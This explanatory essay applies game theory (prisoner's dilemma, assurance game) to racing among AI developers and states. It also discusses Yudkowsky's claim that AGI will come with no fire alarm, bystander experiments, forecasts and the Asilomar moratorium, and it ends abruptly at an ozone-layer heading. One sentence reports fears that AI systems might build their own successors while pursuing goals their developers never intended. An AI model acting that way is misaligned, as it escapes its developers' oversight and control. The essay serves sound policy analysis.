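# Why AI developers and states race when all would prefer a slower pace, and why no fire alarm stops them

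## How can everyone prefer a slower pace and still race?

In an AI race, companies or states develop artificial intelligence as fast as they can because each fears falling behind the others. Many of the people involved would like everyone to go slower. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter stating that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

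The key word is "unilaterally". That same month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how a company can hold that view and keep racing without contradicting itself.

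Restraint, or pacing, means developing AI more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up. It need not mean a halt. When all parties would prefer a slower pace, each would rather everyone slowed than everyone raced, but each may well rank slowing alone as the worst outcome. Spectators at a stadium are in this position when everyone stands. They would all see just as well sitting down, but whoever sits first sees nothing. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than they could be. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applied the idea to AI companies that would like to develop more safely than competition allows.

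Racers don't always prefer a slower pace. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners earn 2 points each per round, while two careful players earn only 1 each. Cutting corners also earns a player more whatever the other player does. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock, and it gives neither player a reason to want a slower pace until the danger is counted. Over the whole race, two players who are always careful expect 59 points each, while two who always cut corners expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. The careful pair does better once the chance of disaster passes about 13 percent. Given the same rewards, a developer who puts the risk at 5 percent would therefore prefer that everyone race, while one who puts it at 30 percent would prefer that everyone slow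 down.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Axios called the AI companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In the story behind the name, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor questions two prisoners separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both get lighter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess.

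Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between slowing and racing. Higher numbers mean that a developer likes the result more.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and since the game is symmetrical, it is better for B too. So they both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had slowed.

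Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium in this game, meaning a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Driving on the right is another example, since no driver gains by moving to the left while everyone else stays on the right. Mutual slowing is not an equilibrium, because either developer could gain a point by racing while the other slows.

Trusting B more would not lead A to slow. Let p be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing then gives A 3p on average, while racing gives 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Racing is worth one point more at every value of p, so A would race even if it were certain that B would slow. A can work this out from its own payoffs, without knowing what B wants.

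### The assurance game

Suppose instead that when one side slows, the other does better by slowing too than by racing ahead, perhaps because the winner would be left with a system it cannot control.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag without a partner gets nothing. Similarly, each AI developer or state prefers to slow down if it expects the other to slow down, and to race if it doesn't. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both slow down and one where both race, and both sides prefer the first.

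They can still end up in the worse one. With p again as the chance that B slows, slowing gives A 4p. Racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is at least as good when

4p ≥ 2 + p, so 3p ≥ 2, so p ≥ 2/3.

If each of two developers thinks the other is as likely to race as to slow down, slowing has an expected payoff of 2 and racing 2.5. Both therefore race, even though both want restraint and would stick to it.

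If the rival races, a party that slows does worse than if it had raced, by an amount L (here 2 − 0 = 2). If the rival slows, a party that slows does better than if it had raced, by an amount G (here 4 − 3 = 1). Slowing is the better choice when the chance that the rival slows is above L/(L + G), which is two-thirds for the payoffs in the table.

The confidence a developer needs in each rival rises quickly with the number of rivals. Suppose a developer has five rivals and slowing works only if all of them slow. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of slowing, the chance that all five slow is only 59 percent, which is less than two-thirds. To reach two-thirds, each rival would need about a 92 percent chance of slowing.

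Researchers disagree about which of the games describes AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race between states to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is an assurance game. They think such a race risks war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning country, so a state confident that its rival was holding back would have no reason to build superintelligence. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and slowing alone 0. With these values, the formula gives a required chance of only one in nine that the rival will hold back, which fits their claim that checks on a treaty could work even if they were far from perfect.

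That low figure depends on L being small. Katzke and Futerman treat falling under a rival's complete military dominance as about as bad as losing control of the AI, so they rate slowing alone as only slightly worse than racing together. A government that thought it could survive a race but not domination would put L much higher. If L were 16 points rather than 1, with everything else unchanged, the required chance would return to two-thirds.

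Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game in three steps. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as able as the most competent people in every cognitive field.) First, they lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 for each side because of the danger of catastrophe. This gives the first table above, which is still a prisoner's dilemma, since making mutual racing worse does not by itself stop anyone from wanting to race. Second, they doubt that the first to build AGI would really dominate everyone else, so they cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, level with mutual restraint. Third, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which produces the assurance game. They ask readers to take the order of these numbers seriously, not their size. Even so,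 the steps show that the disagreement is mostly about how much a lone winner would gain.

### Common knowledge and alarms

In the assurance game, A's choice depends on what it expects B to do, and B's choice depends on what it expects A to do. So besides knowing that the danger is real, A must know that B knows it, and that B knows that A knows it. B must know the same about A.

Philosophers call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has privately heard that the teacher will be late, but each may think that nobody else has. Once one student says it aloud, they all know that the others know too.

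Saying aloud what everyone already knows can change what people do, as an old puzzle in the same entry shows. Two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so both know that at least one of them is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner has sauce on their face, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners wipe it off. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each diner then reasons, "If I were clean, the other would have seen no sauce, known the cook meant them, and wiped their face at the first ring." Both wipe their faces at the second ring. They could not have reasoned this way without the announcement, even though they already knew what it said.

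When nobody makes the announcement, pluralistic ignorance tends to result. People hide their own worry and read the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Students can sit silently through an explanation that none of them follows, because each takes the others' silence for understanding.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, used this to explain fire alarms. He noted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than a bell, yet people hesitate when they see smoke and walk out when they hear the bell. When the bell rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. A fire alarm in this sense is a shared signal that makes it common knowledge that it is time to act on a danger and socially acceptable to do so. Grace (2021) restated the idea for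 AI as a development after which open alarm would be "socially acceptable instead of embarrassing".

A warning shot is an incident that reveals a danger while doing limited damage, like a pan of burning oil that scorches the kitchen wall. The household may then buy an extinguisher, or it may only repaint the wall. According to the explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a warning shot typically involves an AI system misbehaving, whereas a fire alarm concerns AI reaching a high level of ability and need not involve any harm. A warning shot can also serve as a fire alarm, but only if it changes what people expect of one another.

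### Incentives, trust and belief

The prisoner's dilemma isolates the problem of incentives, since a party does better by racing even when its rival is sure to slow. In the assurance game, a party would gladly slow if the other did but doubts that it will, so the obstacle is trust. Beliefs about the danger come before both incentives and trust, because parties who disagree about whether the danger is near will also disagree about the payoffs. Some may see Deadlock, a game in which they prefer mutual racing to mutual slowing, while others see a common interest in slowing. Parties may also privately share the same fear without knowing it.

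Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. One is high trust. The other four concern payoffs, and each matches a cell in the tables: large gains from cooperating together, small losses from cooperating alone, little to gain from exploiting a rival's restraint, and heavy losses when nobody cooperates. In the assurance game, each of these four lowers L/(L + G), which is how likely a rival must be to cooperate before cooperating is the better choice, so better incentives can make up for low trust.

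The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma call for different remedies. Verification, such as inspecting a rival's data centres, lets a party see what the other is doing. Enforcement, such as sanctions, changes what the other stands to gain, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. In the assurance game, good verification may be enough, since a party that can see its rival slowing wants to slow as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, a party still gains the extra point by racing even when it can see its rival slowing.

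If B sees A slow down before making its own choice, B does better by slowing too in the assurance game (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), but by racing in the prisoner's dilemma (also 4 rather than 3). A leader in an assurance game could therefore start the slowdown itself, provided that its rivals saw it slow and slowed too before it lost its lead.

### What an alarm could change

In the assurance game, both developers race if each thinks the other is only 50 percent likely to slow. An alarm that each knows the other has heard could raise that estimate to 90 percent. Slowing would then have an expected payoff of 3.6, compared with 2.9 for racing, so both would slow, even though the alarm changed no payoff and may have given neither of them new information about the danger. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, presumably had this kind of effect in mind when he wrote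 beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that it "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination.

The same alarm doesn't change the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma. With a 90 percent chance that the other side slows, slowing is worth 2.7 and racing 3.7, so racing keeps its one-point advantage.

To make a difference, the alarm would have to change the payoffs, or at least the parties' view of them. Suppose it persuades both developers that a race by either or both of them will do 2 points of expected damage to everyone. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, for mutual racing from 1 to −1, and for slowing alone from 0 to −2, while mutual restraint stays at 3. A developer now prefers to slow if its rival slows, but still prefers to race if its rival races. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to slow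 only if it thinks the other is more than half likely to do the same. If the alarm had persuaded them of only half a point of damage, racing would have remained the better choice whatever the rival did.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which uses a fuller model of two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. While the states fear a rival's lead more than losing control, a race is the only stable outcome. If they come to see losing control as worse, a mutual pause can become stable as well as the race, and if they think it bad enough, each state pauses whatever the other does.

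The model also gives a reason to doubt that any dramatic warning would slow the race. Roussel and colleagues found that certainty about the possibility of superintelligence encourages racing, whereas moderate doubt leaves more room for a pause, because neither side can be sure that racing would succeed. A dramatic demonstration of AI's abilities could remove that doubt while frightening everyone. If the demonstration added 2 points to the expected damage from any race but also added 2 points to the prize for racing alone, racing alone would again be worth 4, against 3 for mutual restraint, and the developers would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

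## Why might advanced AI give no fire alarm?

A fire alarm could change what rivals expect of one another, but Yudkowsky thinks there will be none. In his October 2017 essay, he predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would make it common knowledge that AGI was close and that the time to act had come. He expected warning signs, but ones that people could always dispute. He thought many people in AI were tacitly planning to put off safety work until some future event showed that AGI was near, and he was arguing against that plan.

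In his view, even a firm date would not justify that plan. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien ship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. But most of the essay explains why nobody will get a firm date, starting with a psychology experiment.

### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported it. Eight other groups had three students each, none of whom knew what was going on, and in five of those groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Other students each sat with two actors who had been told to ignore the smoke, and only 10 percent of those students reported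 it.

Someone reported the smoke in 38 percent of the groups of three, compared with 75 percent of the students who sat alone. That comparison understates the effect of being in a group. If each student in a group had acted independently and been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, all three would have stayed silent with a probability of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2 percent. Someone would then have reported it in about 98 percent of groups. Students in groups also took longer to notice the smoke, but the delay was far too short to explain why they sat still for several minutes. According to a textbook from Central New Mexico Community College, students on their own noticed it in about 5 seconds, while the first person in a group took over 20.

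Yudkowsky attributes the groups' silence to pluralistic ignorance, since each student saw only the others' calm faces. His earlier post *Bystander Apathy* adds another cause, diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that someone else will act first. Darley and Latané tested this in a companion experiment. Participants heard another student apparently having a seizure but could not see or talk to the other listeners, so calm faces could not have misled them. Everyone who believed they were the only listener helped, compared with 62 percent of those who believed that four others were listening too. An alarm that ended pluralistic ignorance might therefore still leave each AI developer waiting for another to act first.

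The smoke experiment was small, and the figure of 10 percent comes from one student out of ten. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others does make people less likely to help. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation, much smaller than a fall from 75 percent to 10 percent. It was smaller still when the other bystanders were ordinary participants rather than actors told to do nothing.

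The bystander effect also weakened when people saw the situation as dangerous. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, summarised by the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50 percent of those sitting alone went to help her, against 6 percent of those with company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* goes further than Fischer and colleagues' own summary, taking their results to mean that the effect disappears in violent or dangerous emergencies and can even reverse. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology* describes street-camera footage from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa in which somebody intervened in just over 90 percent of public conflicts. Another study in the same review, however, found no link between the level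 of danger and the chance of intervention.

People will not necessarily react to AI just because it is dangerous. Fischer and colleagues think people react more readily to dangerous emergencies because they recognise them faster and more clearly as real. A man throwing punches is easy to recognise as a threat, but smoke from a vent could have many causes. A danger from AI might be very large and still be as hard to interpret as the smoke.

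*Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* describes cinema experiments in which people who stayed in their seats held others back from leaving. It also mentions a study in which experts relied less than untrained people on information from others. That finding offers little reassurance about the experts who run AI companies, because nobody is an expert on the dangers of advanced AI.

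### Why a bell works better than smoke

Yudkowsky could not remember a single fire alarm that had signaled a real fire. If people stayed seated in the smoke because they thought a fire too unlikely, they should be even less willing to get up for an alarm. But people do get up for alarms, so he concludes that embarrassment keeps them seated in the smoke and that they mistake it for doubt about the fire.

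But the students who had not reported the smoke told Latané and Darley that they had decided it wasn't a fire. They had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. They may have made up these explanations afterwards, to convince themselves as well as the experimenters. But if they believed them at the time, the others' calm had changed their beliefs as well as their willingness to act. Permission to speak would be enough for a researcher who thinks AI is dangerous but is embarrassed to say so, while a researcher who has inferred from colleagues' calm that there is no danger would also need evidence.

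The three students could all see the smoke and see one another seeing it, so the smoke was about as much common knowledge as a ringing bell would be. But they had no shared understanding of what it meant. People agree on what a fire bell means because schools drill children to walk out when it rings. Without those drills, they might hear the bell as just another odd noise.

### Why the signs of AGI would stay arguable

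People who build a new technology can badly misjudge how close it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky argues that people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that this feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

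A forecaster in that position isn't necessarily making an error. Suppose AGI needs one more idea, and each year there is a 1-in-20 chance that somebody has it. The expected wait is then twenty years, and it stays at twenty years until the idea arrives. If AGI instead needed ten ideas, one after another, each taking two years on average, the expected wait would shrink from twenty years to two as the ideas came in, and anyone counting them would see AGI coming. Yudkowsky replies that after each breakthrough, people still won't know how many more they need.

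He adds that AGI will arrive when the best-informed team knows enough to build it, regardless of what the average researcher knows. When Fermi was building his reactor in Chicago, he knew that it would probably work, while a physicist outside the project would still have thought it was decades away.

Recent forecasts fit this rather well. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a good rule would have been to read their "six months" as six to 18 months. People closer to the frontier therefore forecast more accurately, though the best-informed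 now expected too much, whereas Wright and Fermi had expected too little. Because company leaders also had products to sell, an outsider in early 2025 had good reason to discount what they said, but would have been wrong to discount it much.

Researchers also tend to judge distant goals by today's tools. They spend long days struggling to get difficult systems to work, so everything feels hard. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes for something the whole field can barely do with neural networks to become something one computer science graduate can do in a week. The most common answer was five years. A task that is nearly impossible now may therefore become routine much sooner than a forecast of "decades" suggests.

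At a conference where famous researchers were agreeing that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking any, and the other named scores of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the researchers had not based their confident forecasts on a worked-out model of progress.

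He found more evidence in a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave even odds of this within 44 years. Those asked the same about every occupation gave even odds within 121 years, though the two questions sound nearly the same. He thinks respondents gave estimates they had no means of making. A milder explanation is that the second group had first estimated dates for several specific jobs, including one they expected machines to master especially late, and then had to put "all occupations" later still. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a more recent survey in which the gap remains, with median dates of 2047 for AI that can do the tasks and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

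### Chess, Go and ChatGPT

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 with methods that were of little use outside the game, although some people had thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world champion. Yudkowsky argues that this kind of surprise was likely. Suppose ten impressive tasks all look thirty years away, but some are really ten years away and others fifty. The first one that AI masters will be one that looked harder than it was, so people will learn a good deal about that task from the result and rather little about AI in general.

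He became more worried after AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, because it seemed to him to rely on fairly general techniques. But he couldn't say whether a win at Go tends to come ten years before AGI, because there is only one history to look at. Others could reasonably reply that Go, like chess, had turned out to be easier than expected.

That reply is harder to give about language models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people used a single system to write essays, fix code, translate letters and explain tax forms. It's much easier to believe that everyone had overrated the difficulty of chess than that they had overrated thousands of unrelated tasks and one system happened to find the shortcut to each. Willison (2026) quoted the novelist Robin Sloan making much the same point, that engineers built earlier landmark systems for particular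 purposes, while language models turned out to do far more than their training aimed at. Sloan concluded that AGI was already here and that "we'll never know" exactly when it arrived.

Many people would reject Sloan's conclusion, but the remark illustrates Yudkowsky's point. Someone can believe that AI has crossed the line and still be unable to name the day it happened. ChatGPT's release was a very public event, and it gave hundreds of millions of people direct experience of a capable AI system. It also showed companies how large the market was, and they hurried to compete for it.

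Yudkowsky's last reason concerns what leading researchers had said would convince them that AGI was imminent: seeing how to build it with the tools they had, finding that their own work no longer felt difficult, or being impressed by an AI whose intelligence they could not explain away. He thought each of these would happen only when AGI was almost finished, so an alarm that depended on them would come too late.

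### Timing, danger and embarrassment

Almost all of these reasons, including Wright and Fermi, the limits of today's tools, and chess and Go, concern whether people can tell how close AGI is. They don't address whether AGI would be dangerous, and a company that was certain it would arrive next year could still look forward to it.

People who disagree about when AGI will come can also agree that serious harm is likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. But an industrial accident can kill 50 people, and countries don't normally halt an industry over one, so agreeing on this forecast is far from agreeing that developers should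 slow down.

An alarm about timing alone could do harm. If everyone learned that AGI was two years away but still disagreed about the danger, the more optimistic developers would have another reason to hurry. The earlier result from Roussel and colleagues, that certainty about superintelligence encourages racing, is consistent with this.

The claim that embarrassment keeps people from acting rests on the smoke-filled room experiment and on Yudkowsky's sense of how people in AI behaved in 2017. Katja Grace has questioned how much of people's inaction embarrassment explains. Yudkowsky suggested a test for readers who think AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years but feel too unsure to act. They can imagine that everyone else thinks the same and considers a particular response right and proper. If acting then feels easier, uncertainty about the date was not what held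 them back.

By late 2026 that hesitation should have been much weaker, at least in the United States. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from that year, in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. People who say publicly that AI is moving too fast can now see from published polls that most Americans agree with them.

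Researchers seem to have grown less shy too. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping work at the frontier. The employees who signed the July letter feared, as Fortune (2026) described it, that AI systems might build their own successors while pursuing goals their developers never intended.

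The mood had seemed quite different two years earlier, when a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9 percent saw more risks. Members of the team wrote in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* that a threat to humanity's existence was not the researchers' main worry. The surveys used different questions and respondents, so we can't tell from them how many researchers changed their minds. A researcher can also consistently think that AI will do more good than harm and that it should arrive more slowly.

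Voicing worry about AI is still socially risky in some circles. Hendrix quotes President Trump complaining in September 2026 of "negative forces" who were "bringing it up" and shouldn't be. An official in Washington or an executive seeking a government contract might still hesitate to speak up. A fire alarm also does more than make it acceptable to worry, because people who hear it know what to do next. When Americans tell pollsters that AI should slow down, their answers don't specify who should slow down, by how much or starting when.

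### Do forecasters now agree that AGI is near?

Yudkowsky predicted that, almost until AGI arrived, sceptics would keep pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. He also expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep publishing articles about how foolish it was to worry that AI might destroy everything.

AI systems were doing both of those things by late 2026, and some of the papers solved problems that had been open for decades. The heads of several leading companies had called for a slower pace rather than mocking the people who worried. On these points, either he was wrong about how the last years would look, or he was right about the order of events but wrong about how long the sceptics would stay unconvinced.

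He was more accurate in expecting sceptics to find new objections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that AI researchers work with vague goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a new idea has improved a model, which could also slow down an AI doing the same job. It also described a pilot study in which forecasters gave only an 18 percent chance that six years' worth of progress would happen in two, even if AI could beat human researchers on month-long projects.

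Opinion on when advanced AI will arrive has swung back and forth. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and follows AI closely, described how predictions of an early arrival became popular around the start of 2025, after OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Scepticism returned later that year. Then in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting that AI would soon start rapidly improving itself. Meanwhile, the models had "just gradually but relentlessly been getting a bit more useful", without a sudden change that could serve as an alarm.

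Over a longer period, forecasts have clearly moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found that expert forecasts had moved over five years from the middle of the century towards the near term, with prediction markets and models based on computing power pointing to the 2030s. In November 2026, Croxton (2026) reported in *I was seriously wrong* that forecasters had again brought their dates forward sharply as AI sped up research. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot.

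Other well-informed people's forecasts differ from that by decades. In April and May 2026, panelists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI meant a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 and, if that happened, expected it in 2050.

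| Forecasters | When they answered | What they forecast | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | 2027 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts on the panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

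Part of the gap comes from the definitions. An AI could replace the best AI researchers years before it outperformed nearly every lawyer, accountant and architect at a reasonable price. The panel also answered half a year earlier, and AI now changes a lot in that time. In the same survey, the panelists forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, the testing organisation METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

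Still, the experts' uncertainty is very wide. Assuming that agreement comes before 2100, their median estimates were a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Combining these medians with the 80 percent chance that it comes before 2100 gives, very roughly, a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. A government can cite those numbers to justify waiting or Sentinel's to justify acting.

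The panel's question is also close to Yudkowsky's, since it asks when most experts will agree that AGI exists. Such agreement might well work as an alarm, but under the panel's definition, AGI would already be on sale by then.

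## Have other technological dangers had a fire alarm?

Yudkowsky thought that people in AI were waiting for an alarm that would never ring. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, doubts that they are waiting for one. She takes no position on whether AI will have a fire alarm in his sense, but she thinks that hardly any dangers have one, and that even fire does not. In her view, people usually respond to danger through a "normal dance of accumulating evidence and escalating discussion", helped by a few who speak up early and risk looking foolish.

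### How fire alarms get people out of buildings

Grace points out that people often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke-filled room experiment that added an alarm, participants sitting with calm actors still stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when someone in a vest told them to go. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant. An evacuation expert said that diners who had paid for their meals could hear the alarms and smell the smoke, but still thought they had time to finish eating.

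This evidence is rather thin. The professor who ran the filmed experiment never wrote it up, and the film leaves out the most interesting case, a group made up entirely of ordinary participants. But even a few ignored alarms weaken the idea that alarms work by creating common knowledge. Someone who knows that people sometimes ignore alarms can't be certain that the others will treat this one as a reason to leave, or that the others are certain of it. So the alarm has not, strictly speaking, made it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable.

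An alarm can work without meeting that strict standard. In the earlier assurance game, a developer does better by slowing once its rival is at least two-thirds likely to slow. An alarm that raised both developers' estimates from 50 to 70 percent would therefore be enough, even though each would still see a 30 percent chance that the other would not slow. An alarm that raised the estimates only to 60 percent would not change what either developer did. So Grace is right that a partial alarm can help, but rivals could grow more worried for a long time before any of them slowed.

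Grace suggests several other ways fire alarms work. They wake people who are asleep. They also give people objective evidence to point to, so they don't have to defend their own judgment. Grace would feel a little foolish searching the house because she thought she smelled smoke, but less foolish if an alarm had gone off. Similarly, a researcher who is nervous about AI can cite a survey Grace helped run, in which the median machine learning expert put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5 percent.

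Authority may matter more. In schools and dormitories, people leave partly because anyone who stays will have to argue with the university police or the fire brigade. The dean wrote the evacuation rule long before any fire, so writing it didn't look fearful. An alarm also gives people an excuse to leave, since even someone sure there is no fire wants to escape the horrible noise. Grace predicts that free beer outside would also get people to leave.

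She isn't convinced that people stay seated mainly because they are ashamed of fear. She thinks she would find it similarly hard to leave a quiet room if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. People may dislike doing what nobody else in the room is doing, especially if it looks like an attempt to lead the group and nobody follows. If so, telling them it's fine to be afraid would solve only part of the problem.

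Grace bases her remedies on these mechanisms. Someone can go first and accept the embarrassment. Organisers can split an audience into pairs or groups of five, where people find it easier to admit worry. Companies can appoint the equivalent of fire wardens, who have the authority to tell colleagues to stop a project. Institutions can write cautious rules early, before caution becomes embarrassing. Grace also suggests building an alarm for AI by choosing a measure of risk in advance and getting respected bodies to agree on what people should do when it reaches a certain level.

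All of this would help people who are too embarrassed to act. It would do much less for a company that openly admits its worry but races because its rivals are racing. A study of how people handled earlier dangers should therefore consider what they stood to lose by holding back, as well as whether they heard an alarm.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, worried that the combined DNA could get into living bacteria and infect laboratory workers. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), Berg was annoyed and found this hard to believe, but he talked to colleagues and put the experiments on hold.

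The following summer, scientists at a conference learned of a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. They voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as work with animal tumour viruses and work that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that all of them complied.

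About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided that the research should resume under strict guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. Scientists had gone from the new method to a moratorium in one year and to detailed rules in three, without an accident prompting them.

The letter itself was the nearest thing to an alarm, although it reported no injury or outbreak. It appeared in both *Science* and *Nature*, signed by some of the world's best-known molecular biologists, so laboratories everywhere learned that the field's leaders were stopping and that their competitors had read the same appeal. This supports Grace's claim that people can build alarms and fits Yudkowsky's claim that common knowledge helps people to act.

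The scientists' incentives changed as well. On the last night at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin described what could happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt anyone. The talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. Many scientists also feared that outsiders would regulate the field if scientists didn't. The NIH paid for most of the research, and once the guidelines were out, it could withhold money from anyone who broke them.

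The moratorium required fairly little sacrifice. It stopped some kinds of experiment for seven months, in a small field with almost nothing to sell. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the techniques as yet had "no practical application". Scientists had to put off experiments they were eager to do, though, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon turned against it. Berg believed that the prospect of commercial products later ended political interest in a ban. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) doubted that the same approach would work in newer controversies, which often involved economic self-interest.

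The research turned out to be safe, so nobody knows whether the same scientists would have given up a line of work that was promising but truly dangerous. Grace found one reason to doubt that they would have. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another organiser, all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be.

### The ozone layer

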